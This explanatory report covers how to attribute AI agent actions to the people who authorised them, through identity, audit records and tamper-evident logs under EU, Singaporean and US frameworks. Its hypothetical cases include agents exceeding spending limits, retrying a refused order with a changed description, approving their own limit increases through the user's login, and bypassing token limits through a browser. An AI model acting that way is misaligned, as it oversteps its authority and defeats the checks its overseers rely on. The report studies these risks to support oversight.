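# Attributing AI actions to the people who authorised them: what accountability requires

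## What it means to hold someone accountable for an AI action

Holding someone accountable for an AI action means establishing what the software did, whether anyone had permitted it, and who has to answer for the result. Much of the vocabulary comes from computer security, where identity management specialists have worked for decades to tie each action in a system to a known user. That is harder with AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to take actions in other systems, such as calling a service or making a payment, often without a person approving each step. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, including the Australian Signals Directorate, notes that some agents also create sub-agents to handle parts of a task.

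At a hypothetical company, an employee authorises an AI purchasing agent to spend up to €5,000 on parts until Friday. The agent delegates contact with the supplier to a sub-agent. On Thursday the supplier receives an order for €7,200, which is within the deadline but €2,200 over the limit.

The company is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The employee is the authorising identity, the identified person, role or organisation whose permission an action depends on. The agents need credentials, data such as keys or tokens that a party presents to prove its identity or permissions. Authentication establishes who a party is, and authorisation determines what it may do. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that an outsider such as the supplier should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent,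 that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the agent has the permissions it needs.

Delegation connects the employee to the agents. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, defines delegation as conferring a subset of one's own authority on another party. Successive delegations form a delegation chain, which here runs from the company through the employee and the purchasing agent to the sub-agent. Each step should pass on no more authority than the giver holds, a property that Reece calls attenuation. Under that rule, the employee's original permission could not authorise a €7,200 order, however it was delegated. The company needs evidence to establish whether someone with the power to raise the limit did so before the order went out, or whether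 the order exceeded what anyone had permitted.

How the employee set the limit also matters. South and colleagues describe a traveller who could give an agent credit card details in its prompt and tell it to keep to a budget. They prefer secure storage for the card and a spending limit that the system enforces. If the €5,000 limit was only written in the purchasing agent's instructions, it held only as long as the agent followed them.

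### Attribution, decision record and integrity guarantee

To sort out the order, the company needs attribution, a decision record and an integrity guarantee. Attribution links a specific action to the agent that performed it and to its authorising identity. A decision record stores what the employee asked and permitted, what the agents did and what resulted. An integrity guarantee makes later changes to that record detectable.

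These requirements appear in laws and frameworks in different words. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a taxonomy for governing the identities of AI systems, groups verified identities, tamper-evident records and clearly assigned accountability under a single purpose. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how agents can log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way, and how to bind those actions to a human's authorisation.

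Suppose the company has a detailed and well-protected log, but the agents worked through the employee's own login. The employee then appears in the log as the buyer. If the employee denies placing the order, the login cannot show whether the employee or an agent placed it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the agency's identity specialists, says that giving agents personal and work credentials has quickly become common. It also warns that agents running commands with a user's authorisation undermine non-repudiation, which means evidence strong enough that a party cannot credibly deny an action or an approval.

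Now suppose each agent has its own identity and the log is safe, but the log records only the bare event. The company can see that the sub-agent ordered €7,200 worth of parts under the employee's authority, but not whether the sub-agent received the €5,000 limit, whether the supplier changed its price, or whether a manager approved a higher sum on Wednesday. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) observe in another IETF draft, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, that traditional logs of financial transactions typically capture an event such as "payment executed" without clearly linking it to the user's intent, the approvals or the delegation steps. Their architecture is meant to supply those links.

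A logged approval for €7,200, with the employee's name and Wednesday's date on it, cannot settle the dispute if an administrator could have added it on Friday. Without an integrity guarantee, the same doubt applies to every entry in the log, including those nobody altered. The company may be content to trust its own database, but the supplier has less reason to in an argument over whether the order stands. Kühlewind and Birkholz treat the store of records as logically distinct from the agent because self-kept records are useful to an operator but do not provide non-repudiation for an outsider.

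### Which software acted, who authorised it, and who must answer

The question "who did it?" can mean which person or software acted, who authorised the action, or who must answer for it. When an employee orders parts by hand, the employee may be the answer to all three. In the example, the sub-agent placed the order and the employee authorised the errand, but it is still open whether the employee, the team that configured the purchasing agent, or the company as a whole must answer for it.

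"Accountability" can mean that an action is traceable to someone or that someone must answer for it. Several entries in NIST's glossary of security terms define it as the property that an entity's actions can be traced uniquely to that entity. Another entry concerns a person who looks after equipment or cryptographic keys and must answer to the proper authority for their loss or misuse. A further entry combines the two senses, describing activities as traceable to individuals "who may then be held responsible for their actions". Under that definition, tracing makes it possible to hold someone responsible, but somebody still has to decide whether to do so.

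Identifying the software that acted requires a separate label for each instance of an agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls for such identifiers because identical peers or sub-agents are otherwise hard to tell apart. If the purchasing agent had started three copies of the same sub-agent to contact three suppliers, a log entry reading "supplier sub-agent" would not show which copy acted.

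Finding the person who authorised an action is a separate task from finding the agent that performed it. Booth and colleagues put linking users to agents under access delegation, and linking actions to the non-human entity that performed them under logging. A system can do either without the other. Even when a system does both, attribution does not show that the person approved the action. The employee authorised an errand with a spending limit, so attributing the €7,200 order to the employee means only that the agents were working under the employee's permission when they exceeded it.

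*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which binds an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. The purchasing agent's permission has lapsed by Saturday, but the agent still has an owner. In the paper's technical design, the owner also issues the delegation, so one person holds both roles. A company may well split them, with an IT department owning an agent to which dozens of employees delegate tasks. *Who Governs the Machine?* requires a designated human owner for every AI identity, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists assigning operational accountability among principals as a separate control from identifiers.

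Reece defines the principal as the human, or other "ultimately-accountable entity", on whose behalf an agent acts. This suits a technical standard, which needs somebody at the root of the chain of authority, but it assumes that the principal is accountable. A credential that names a principal can prove where the authority came from, but law and contract determine whether that party should bear the loss.

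The questions depend on one another in practice. In an example from Kühlewind and Birkholz, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Without records that link the steps, the user cannot tell which of the three agents was at fault, and so does not know whom to ask for a refund.

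### The audit verdict

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out formally what an investigator would need to reach a defensible conclusion. It first distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability, the goal, means that an auditor can tell whether the system followed its policies and, if it did not, who or what was responsible. Auditability is the property of a system that produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for this. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. If somebody at the company investigates the order the following Monday, they are auditing, and how much they can establish depends largely on what the systems had recorded by Thursday.

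Their main claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is close to true by definition, since they treat accountability as achievable only when an auditor can reach a conclusion from the record alone. Under a looser rule, the company could make each department pay for whatever its agents order. Somebody would then answer for the €7,200 without anyone reconstructing Thursday's events, but the company would still have to know whose agent it was, and the rule would not help it find out what to repair.

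The conclusion of an audit, in their scheme, is a verdict with five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, c the context in which it occurred, ν the finding on compliance with a stated policy, r the responsible component or chain of components, and σ the integrity guarantee that protects the supporting record. For the €7,200 order the parts look like this:

| Part | Auditor's question | The order | Element |
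|---|---|---|---|
| s | What happened? | An order for €7,200 worth of parts reached the supplier on Thursday | Decision record |
| c | In what context? | An errand with a €5,000 ceiling, open until Friday; a handover to a sub-agent; any refusals, retries or approvals along the way | Decision record |
| ν | Did it comply? | It violates the spending limit, unless somebody had raised it; it complies with the deadline | Decision record, read against the policy |
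| r | Who was responsible? | Sub-agent, purchasing agent, employee, company | Attribution |
| σ | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Depends on how the company protects its log, which the facts of the case leave open | Integrity guarantee |

Nian and colleagues restrict the compliance finding to structural policies, which are rules that a machine can check, such as a requirement for prior approval before an agent uses a certain tool. An instruction to buy only sensible parts would not qualify. The finding for a structural policy can be comply, violate, or undecidable, which they write as ⊥. If the company allows orders above the limit when a manager approves them first, but the log has no field for approvals, then whether the order complied is undecidable, however much other detail the log contains.

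The paper states this as a proposition. Let F be the set of fields that a policy π requires, and let L be the audit record. If even one field in F is missing from every recorded step that could bear on the policy, then π(L) = ⊥. The paper acknowledges that the result is not deep, but it matters considerably in practice because whoever designs the log decides in advance which disputes it can resolve. The spending limit shows how easily a field goes missing. The limit applies to the whole errand, so if the agent had already bought parts for €3,000, a later order for €2,500 would also break it, and an auditor could discover this only if the record covered the earlier purchase.

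The paper traces the responsible chain, r, backwards from the immediate executor to the originating principal, and counts an action as fully attributed only when the record shows every link. A log that shows the sub-agent's call to the supplier, but not which agent assigned its task, provides only one of the four links. Sometimes there is no single chain. The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes agents that plan, retrieve information and execute, each within a limited scope, and that together produce an error while approving payments, making it difficult to say which component or design choice caused the error. In such cases, Nian and colleagues would replace the chain with a graph of which component influenced which. With either method, r identifies the parties involved but does not specify how to divide blame among them.

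The paper argues that all five parts are necessary because each depends on a separate condition, which can fail while the others hold. A system can log many events but omit the approvals needed to determine compliance. It can also record each action but miss the context. For example, if the company's purchasing system had refused the order once, and the sub-agent had changed the description of the goods and tried again, a log of successful orders would show an ordinary purchase. A record can support the compliance check but fail to connect a sub-agent's call to the agent behind it. A record that appears to do everything else can still allow undetected edits.

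The argument that the conditions are necessary is persuasive, but "independently" is too strong a word, because a failure in one can cause others to fail. Nian and colleagues also say that compliance checks cannot cover actions or phases missing from the record, and that the other four conditions all depend on integrity. It is less certain that five conditions are enough. Nian and colleagues consider timeliness, interpretability and privacy as candidates for a sixth, but conclude that the existing conditions already cover the first two and that privacy is a constraint on audit design. They concede that they have no formal proof that the five are complete. They also have not audited a deployed system from start to finish, and they offer no empirical guidance on how complete a record has to be.

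The five parts are stricter than the three elements in one respect, because to determine ν an auditor has to compare the log of events with what the employee had permitted. A company could give every agent its own identity, log every order and sign every entry, and still get no verdict on the €7,200 if it had never stored the €5,000 limit.

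## What laws and frameworks ask for

Whether the company had a legal duty to store the €5,000 limit depends on what its agents were doing. The European Union's AI Act will require logs from AI systems it classes as high-risk. EU financial rules already require investment firms to identify the person or algorithm behind a trade. Neither covers an order for parts, so the most relevant documents for an ordinary purchasing agent are voluntary: a framework from Singapore's government, a consultation paper from NIST and proposals from researchers.

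These texts differ in purpose and legal force, but the same questions apply to each: whose identity must appear in the record, what else the record must contain, and what must protect it from later changes.

### The EU AI Act

Most duties in the AI Act concern high-risk systems. Some of these systems are part of products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts. Others serve a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing. The duties fall mainly on the provider, which puts a system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Annex III does not list buying parts, but a company whose agent screened job applicants would be the deployer of a high-risk system.

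Article 12, on record-keeping, says that a high-risk system must allow events to be logged automatically over its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must be able to capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring by the provider after the system reaches the market, and to monitoring by the deployer while it is in use.

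Beyond those purposes, Article 12 has no general list of fields to log. A hiring agent's log might show when the agent ran, which applications it read and how it ranked them. The article does not require the log to include the name of the recruiter who started the agent, the recruiter's instructions, or a separate identifier for each agent. It mentions "traceability" of the system's functioning, which is closer to a record of how the system ran than to attribution of its actions to a person.

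A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. The log must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Under Article 14(5), at least two people generally have to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The people identified in the log may therefore not include the officer who decided to run the search.

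Another rule for biometric searches connects a particular use of the system to an identifiable authority that permitted it, which the Act's general logging rule does not do. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, police who search existing footage for a particular suspect or convicted person must request authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. The police must document each use in the relevant file, and if the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the personal data.

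Article 19 of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep automatically generated logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A job applicant who challenges a rejection after eight months might find that the log no longer exists, unless the employer had decided that hiring called for a longer period.

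Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's own control. If a hiring agent delegates a background check to another company's agent, the second company holds the log of that check. That company may be neither the provider nor the deployer of the high-risk system, in which case these articles do not require it to keep any logs.

Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) do not require logs to be protected against tampering or alterations to be detectable, although a deployer that alters a log has arguably failed to keep it. Article 15 requires cybersecurity for high-risk systems, including resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to change a system's use, outputs or performance. It does not mention logs, and the requirement about third parties does not cover an administrator who backdates an approval.

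### When the AI Act's logging rules start

The logging duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation's preamble attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Texts from before July 2026, including *Who Governs the Machine?*, give the earlier date of 2 August 2026 for the main high-risk requirements.

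The postponement left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged, but some products may have lighter or different duties. The Commission can limit specific requirements, including those in Articles 12 and 19, where other product law offers equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. Machinery moves to its own regulation, and the Commission must add requirements there that reflect Article 19, among others.

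Many older systems will be exempt from these duties. The Act's high-risk rules apply to a system marketed before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model, provided at least one unit was lawfully marketed before that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Developers of AI agents often change the underlying model, the instructions or the available tools, so whether an older agent stays exempt will depend largely on which of those changes count as significant.

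The amended Act mentions agents only in passing. A new Annex XIV lists codes for the types of AI system that conformity assessment bodies, which check products against the rules, are competent to assess. "Agentic AI" appears there under emerging technologies. The entry does not require anyone to give an agent an identity or to record who authorised it.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. Authorities presume that a provider meets the corresponding requirements if it follows a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal. On 5 June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither the international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, nor its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was final. The international standard had reached the final-draft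 stage, and the European one was at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on a draft.

The European draft is CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), whose first part covers logging. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry summarises it as a set of terms, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The earlier ISO/IEC draft (2025) covers common logging capabilities, an information model for events, security and privacy. A catalogue entry from that stage gives a publication date of 14 June 2027, less than six months before the first logging duties begin. A standard could add the protection against tampering that the articles leave out, but providers could still show compliance in another way.

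### The precedent in trade reporting

EU investment firms have had to identify the software behind their trades since January 2018. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590 specifies what a firm must report to its financial regulator about each transaction, normally by the end of the next working day. Article 8 requires the firm to identify the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision, meaning the choice to buy or sell a particular financial instrument. Article 9 requires the same for execution, which includes choosing the trading venue.

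Suppose an asset manager invests a client's money under a discretionary mandate, which allows it to pick investments without asking the client each time. The firm's algorithm decides to buy shares in a carmaker. An employee called Anna Keller, a German citizen born on 2 March 1985, chooses the exchange. The fields that deal with identity would look like this:

| Field | Whom or what it identifies | Entry |
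|---|---|---|
| Executing entity | The firm that carried out the trade | The firm's legal entity identifier, a 20-character code |
| Buyer | The party that acquires the shares | The client's identifier |
| Buyer's decision maker | The party that decides for the buyer | The firm's legal entity identifier again, because of the mandate |
| Investment decision within firm (field 57) | The person or algorithm that chose the shares | REBALANCE02 |
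| Execution within firm (field 59) | The person or algorithm that chose how to execute the trade | DE19850302ANNA#KELLE |

Keller's code starts with her nationality. For German citizens, the rest is the date of birth and the first five letters of each name, with # replacing any missing letters. The firm makes up the algorithm's identifier, which can be up to 50 characters long. Article 8 requires this identifier to be unique to a set of code or a trading strategy, and the firm must use it consistently and never reuse it for a different algorithm.

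The wording applies however the algorithm works, so it seems to cover an AI agent that selects trades. Almost nine years of reporting show that a legal duty to attribute automated decisions can work, at least in a closely supervised industry where firms already had to report their transactions.

Much of the attribution in these reports can also depend on criteria that the firm sets in advance. When several people make an investment decision, the firm uses its criteria to report the one with primary responsibility. It does the same when people and algorithms share the execution. Each field therefore identifies only one person or algorithm per trade and omits the others involved.

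When field 57 identifies an algorithm, it does not show who approved it or switched it on. If the €7,200 order had been for shares and the company had been an investment firm, field 57 would probably have contained a code for the purchasing agent, and field 59 might have contained one for the sub-agent. The regulator would have known which firm to ask, but the report would not have included the employee's name or the €5,000 limit.

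The codes also would not distinguish between copies of a sub-agent that run the same code. It is unclear when an AI agent becomes a new algorithm, because a firm can change the agent's behaviour considerably by rewriting its instructions without changing its program code.

The financial rules go further than the AI Act in protecting the integrity of records. Delegated Regulation 2017/590 requires secure reporting systems and a way to authenticate the source of a report. Because the regulator receives its own copy, a firm cannot quietly rewrite an entry and has to cancel the report and submit a new one. Article 72 of a companion measure, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565, covers the records that investment firms keep themselves. It requires corrections, and the content before each correction, to be easy to identify, and prohibits any other manipulation or alteration. Firms must keep data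 on their orders and transactions for five years.

Under the European Commission's text of Article 26(6) of the AI Act, financial institutions must keep the logs of high-risk AI systems as part of the documentation that financial services law requires. An investment firm's AI logs may therefore be better protected than those of an employer that uses AI for hiring, even though the AI Act itself draws no such distinction.

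### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, has published voluntary guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Version 1.5, published on 20 May 2026 and updated on 5 June, incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework describes its recommendations on identity as best practices for the time being, because the technology is still developing.

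Section 2.1.2 recommends giving each agent a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically. The organisation should tie this identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, and issue and track all identities centrally. It should also record whether the agent acts independently, on behalf of a particular user or in some other capacity.

Under these recommendations, the purchasing agent would have its own identity, and the company would have a record that the agent was acting for the employee. The sub-agent's identity could be linked to the purchasing agent alone, because the recommendations allow a link to a supervising agent. An investigator would then need the purchasing agent's records to trace the sub-agent to a person, and couldn't do so if the company had deleted them.

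The same section recommends that an agent's authority be narrow, limited to a period or session, and generally non-transferable. Users should not be able to grant an agent more authority than they have themselves, and the organisation should clearly record these delegations. A company that followed this advice would presumably have stored the €5,000 limit with the employee's name and the Friday deadline.

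If authority is non-transferable by default, the purchasing agent cannot pass on its permission, and the sub-agent needs its own authorisation. Reece's IETF draft instead assumes that a party in the chain passes on a subset of its authority. Either approach can keep the sub-agent under €5,000, but the first would leave a record of a separate grant to the sub-agent, and the second a record of successively narrower grants. IMDA acknowledges that most current authentication systems assume a single, unique individual and work poorly when an agent serves several users with different permissions or creates its own sub-agents.

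For the decision record, the framework treats logging as a core component of an agent and says the log should cover actions, decisions and interactions across all the agent's components. It also recommends human approval for significant steps, including payments, and suggests letting users set their own thresholds, such as a purchase amount above which the agent has to ask. A threshold of €5,000 would have either stopped Thursday's order or produced a record of who approved it. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require the approver to give a written reason.

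IMDA also states that the organisations deploying agents and the humans overseeing them remain accountable for those agents, and it encourages organisations to divide responsibilities among teams in advance. In one of its case studies, the owner of a report-drafting system at PwC Singapore remains accountable for its responsible use, while a separate team builds and monitors the system and specialists approve its drafts. IMDA advises organisations to clarify obligations in their contracts with outside suppliers and to ask for features such as identity tokens for each agent and logs of tool calls.

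The weak point is the integrity of the log. The framework recommends identities that others can verify cryptographically, but neither its identity recommendations nor its description of logging includes a similar way to verify log entries. The company could therefore prove that the sub-agent was genuine but still be unable to prove that nobody had edited the entry describing what it did.

### The US consultation

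The United States has so far only consulted on this. The NIST concept paper by Booth and colleagues imposes no requirements. It seeks views on whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, whether that identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action. It also asks about tamper-proof logs and "binding back to human authorization".

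All three elements are therefore present, but as problems to solve. Adding intent to the log would be particularly hard, because a log can record the order for €7,200 as an event, but the reason for it might exist only in the text the model generated while working, if it exists at all.

The project would begin with agents inside an enterprise, where an organisation has more control over the agents and the systems they use. It would leave out external agents from untrusted sources, although later phases could address public-facing agents or those of individuals. This is a significant limitation for attribution. The company knows the purchasing agent as an internal system with a known owner, but the supplier is dealing with external software and cannot look in the company's directory to see who authorised it.

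The comment period closed on 2 April 2026. The document history on NIST's page for the paper by Booth and colleagues lists only the original draft of 5 February. If the project goes ahead, its main product will be a practice guide with examples built from commercially available technology. The guide would help a company work out how to attribute an agent's actions, but would not require the company to attribute them.

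### Principles from researchers, and China's plans for registration

The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting in Singapore that May. It has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, a broader authorship than any of the government texts. In its companion report on managing the risks of agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles. Two of them, traceable identity and auditability, together cover all three parts of the definition.

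Traceable identity means being able to establish "which agent did what, on whose behalf, and with what authorisation". Each agent should have a unique, verifiable identifier and non-transferable credentials limited in scope and time. These let outsiders check whom they are dealing with, help investigators attribute actions afterwards, and make it possible to intervene when an agent malfunctions. Such a check would have helped the supplier on Thursday, before it accepted the order.

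The report recommends that developers build ways for an agent to carry proof of who authorised it and within what scope. Deployers should manage the credentials and renew the agent's attestation when the underlying model changes. Cloud platforms should bind credentials to a trusted environment so that a thief cannot use them elsewhere. The report adds that if an agent keeps running after the session in which a user authorised it, a problem the Friday deadline happens to avoid, the organisation needs a policy on whether the credentials expire, transfer or require fresh approval.

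Bengio and colleagues say auditability requires that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions. They recommend a log that includes inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and traces of reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. Deployers should make the log tamper-evident. When several agents work together, the operator of the coordinating layer should keep their audit trails coherent.

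The report overstates how far official rules have come. It says regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are "automatic, tamper-evident, and comprehensive enough" to reconstruct a chain of decisions. Article 12 of the AI Act, which it presents as the most explicit codification, requires automatic logs but does not mention tampering. The passages it quotes on this point from other official texts call for logs, traceability or a log audit mechanism, but do not mention tamper evidence either. Its concrete examples of tamper evidence come from companies, including IBM and Alibaba Cloud. The report also treats Article 13 as a baseline for agent identity, although that article is about explaining a high-risk system to the organisation using it.

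Its survey is more informative about China, where officials are planning for agent identity on a national scale. According to Bengio and colleagues, a 2026 implementation guide from the Cyberspace Administration of China calls for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, deployment, declared capabilities and compliance certification. A Chinese standards committee has started work on identifiers for both agent packages and individual instances, which could distinguish between copies of the same agent. The supplier could use such a register to learn what sort of agent had contacted it, but would still need evidence of the delegation to learn that an employee had authorised an errand of up to €5,000.

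*Who Governs the Machine?* is an academic proposal for organisations that manage machine identities across several jurisdictions. Its Machine Identity Governance Taxonomy has six domains: identity life cycle, authentication, access, accountability, the supply chain, and coordination between legal systems. The accompanying list of risks has 37 sub-categories. The paper reports that machine identities, including service accounts, automated workflows and AI agents, outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1. The taxonomy requires each machine identity to have a human owner, and assigning them would be a substantial administrative task at that ratio.

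The paper also raises a permissions problem that the more general frameworks omit. An agent may take a series of steps that are each authorised but whose combined effect nobody approved, as when several smaller orders together exceed the €5,000. Traditional access management checks whether an identity may perform an action but does not usually add up its past actions. The paper therefore argues for checking an agent's access against the scope of its task as the work proceeds. It also criticises AI laws for being too vague about accountability among multiple agents, and the wording of Article 12 supports this criticism.

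### Whether any one regime demands all three

The EU rules for investment firms come closest to a binding version of the whole definition. They require an identity for the decision maker, a record of the transaction and restrictions on altering records. But these requirements are spread over several legal acts and apply only to a regulated industry. The identity can also be an algorithm's code linked only to the firm's name, and the transaction report has no field for the trading limits set for the algorithm.

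The AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep records from December 2027 at the earliest. Outside its special rules on biometrics, its logging provisions do not require those records to identify the person who authorised an action, and they do not guarantee the records' integrity. The Singapore Consensus and the Machine Identity Governance Taxonomy include records, the authoriser's identity and an integrity guarantee, but both are voluntary.

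The three-part definition therefore combines several sources. The record requirement has support in the AI Act, the identity requirement draws on security practice and guidance such as IMDA's, and the integrity guarantee has a legal precedent mainly in finance. The definition is a reasonable standard for judging an agent system, but the law does not currently require all of it for a purchasing agent. The supplier could still insist on it, and writing the identity, logging and integrity requirements into the contract would make the voluntary recommendations binding between the two companies.

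| Regime | Legal force | Identity | Record | Integrity guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Binding for high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | None in general; the people who verify results in remote biometric identification | Automatic event logs, kept for at least six months | None in these articles |
| EU rules for investment firms, Delegated Regulations 2017/590 and 2017/565 | Binding now, for investment firms | The firm, plus the person or algorithm responsible for the decision and for its execution | A report on each transaction; order and transaction data kept for five years | Authenticated reports to the regulator; visible corrections and no other alteration of the firm's records |
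| IMDA | Voluntary | A unique agent identity tied to a supervising agent, user or department | Actions, decisions, interactions and delegations of authority | Verifiable agent identity, but no equivalent in the recommendations on logging |
| Booth and colleagues | Consultation only | Questions about agent identity and its link to human authorisation | Questions about logging actions and intent | Question about tamper-proof, verifiable logs |
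| Bengio and colleagues | Voluntary | A verifiable agent identifier with proof of who authorised the agent | Inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces | Tamper-evident logs |
| *Who Governs the Machine?* | Academic proposal | A verified machine identity with a designated human owner | Records that support accountability | Tamper-evident records |

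## Giving an agent an identity and tying it to the person who authorised it

A contract can require the company to trace every order, but the company can comply only if its systems can tell agents apart from people and from each other. That depends on how the agents get access. They can share a service account with other programs, use the employee's own credentials, or each have a separate identity and an explicit grant of permission.

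### Three ways to give an agent access

A service account belongs to software instead of a person. At the example company, the purchasing agent might share one with a stock-checking script and a program that matches invoices to deliveries.

| Access | What the log can prove about the €7,200 order | Set-up | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | One of the programs with the key placed it | One account and one key | Nobody can tell which program acted, and cancelling the key stops all of them |
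| Employee's credentials | Someone or something logged in as the employee placed it | Almost none | The order looks like one the employee placed by hand |
| Separate identity with delegation | The sub-agent placed it under the employee's permission | Registering each agent, setting rules for issuing tokens, and making the ordering system check them | The system refuses the order, or accepts it and leaves a visible mismatch with the permission |

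Developers are drawn to the first two options because existing login systems suit agents poorly. OAuth 2.0 is the common standard for letting one application use another on a person's behalf, as when a calendar app reads someone's flight bookings. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, explains that OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that access is delegated only once. Unmodified, it leads developers either to let the agent reuse the employee's token or to give it a long-lived key with very broad access. Such keys are poor identifiers. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) notes that an access token for a service usually identifies only a user or device, and cannot show that the same agent used two different services.

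An agent that uses the employee's credentials is impersonating the employee, in the terminology of *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues. This obscures who placed an order and also undermines later approvals. Suppose the employee may raise the limit by clicking a button, and the log shows a click on Wednesday. If the agent was logged in as the employee, it could have clicked the button itself. Reece concludes that no evidence can then establish that someone other than the agent approved the increase.

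A separate identity avoids the problem only if the agent has no other way into the ordering system. If the agent can also control a browser in which the employee is still logged in, it can place the order there and bypass the limits on its token. To prevent this, Reece says, the agent's environment should hold none of the employee's credentials, and the ordering system should recognise and reject agents that use personal logins.

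Separate identities for agents are fairly new. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether such schemes would work at scale, and listed cost, integration with existing systems and resistance to tampering among the problems to solve.

### A token for the purchasing agent and one for its sub-agent

Token exchange allows a program to trade one token for another that suits a particular job. For the purchasing agent, it could work like this:

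1. The employee logs in to the company's authorisation server, which issues tokens. The server returns a token that represents the employee. It should work only at that server, so that the agent cannot use it to log in elsewhere.
2. The purchasing agent sends the server this token as the "subject token" and its own credential as the "actor token". It also specifies the system it wants to use and the permissions it needs.
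3. The server validates both tokens and checks whether the agent may act for the employee. A field in the employee's token called `may_act` can name the agent for this purpose. The server should also authenticate whoever sends the request, because otherwise a thief could trade a stolen token for new ones.
4. The server issues a new token, which it normally signs, containing both identities.

The contents of the new token might look like this:

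```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.company.example",
  "sub": "employee@company.example",
  "scope": "catalogue:read order:max-eur-5000",
  "exp": 1797004800,
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent-01" }
}
```

The subject, `sub`, is the employee, and the actor, `act`, is the purchasing agent. The issuer, `iss`, is the authorisation server, and the audience, `aud`, is the company's ordering system. The expiry, `exp`, is 16:00 UTC on Friday 11 December 2026, written as the number of seconds since the start of 1970.

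The `scope` field contains the permissions. OAuth leaves their meaning to each service, so the company has to define `order:max-eur-5000` and program the ordering system to enforce it.

On Thursday the purchasing agent starts a sub-agent to deal with the supplier. The sub-agent sends the purchasing agent's token to the server as the subject token, with its own credential as the actor token, and receives this:

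```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.company.example",
  "sub": "employee@company.example",
  "scope": "order:max-eur-5000",
  "exp": 1796922000,
  "act": {
    "sub": "supplier-subagent-07",
    "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent-01" }
  }
}
```

The employee is still the subject. The sub-agent is now the current actor, and the purchasing agent has moved one level down. The sub-agent cannot search the catalogue, and its token expires at 17:00 UTC on Thursday.

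An order for €7,200 should now fail. If the ordering system enforces the limit, it refuses the order and can log the employee and both agents. If it checks only that the token is genuine and includes some permission to order, the order goes through. The company can still show that the order exceeded the permission if it kept the token's contents.

The standard does not guarantee several features of this example. If the agent sends no actor token, the result is impersonation, and the new token identifies only the employee. Even with an actor token, the server's policy determines whether the new token contains both identities. The standard also does not require the sub-agent's permissions to be narrower than the purchasing agent's. As Reece notes, whether they are narrower often depends only on the issuer's policy, and an outside recipient cannot verify it from what the agent presents.

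Cancelling permission can also fail, because an exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the employee cancelled the errand at noon on Thursday, the sub-agent's token could stay valid until 17:00 unless the company had built a way to pass on the cancellation.

### Why earlier actors are for information only

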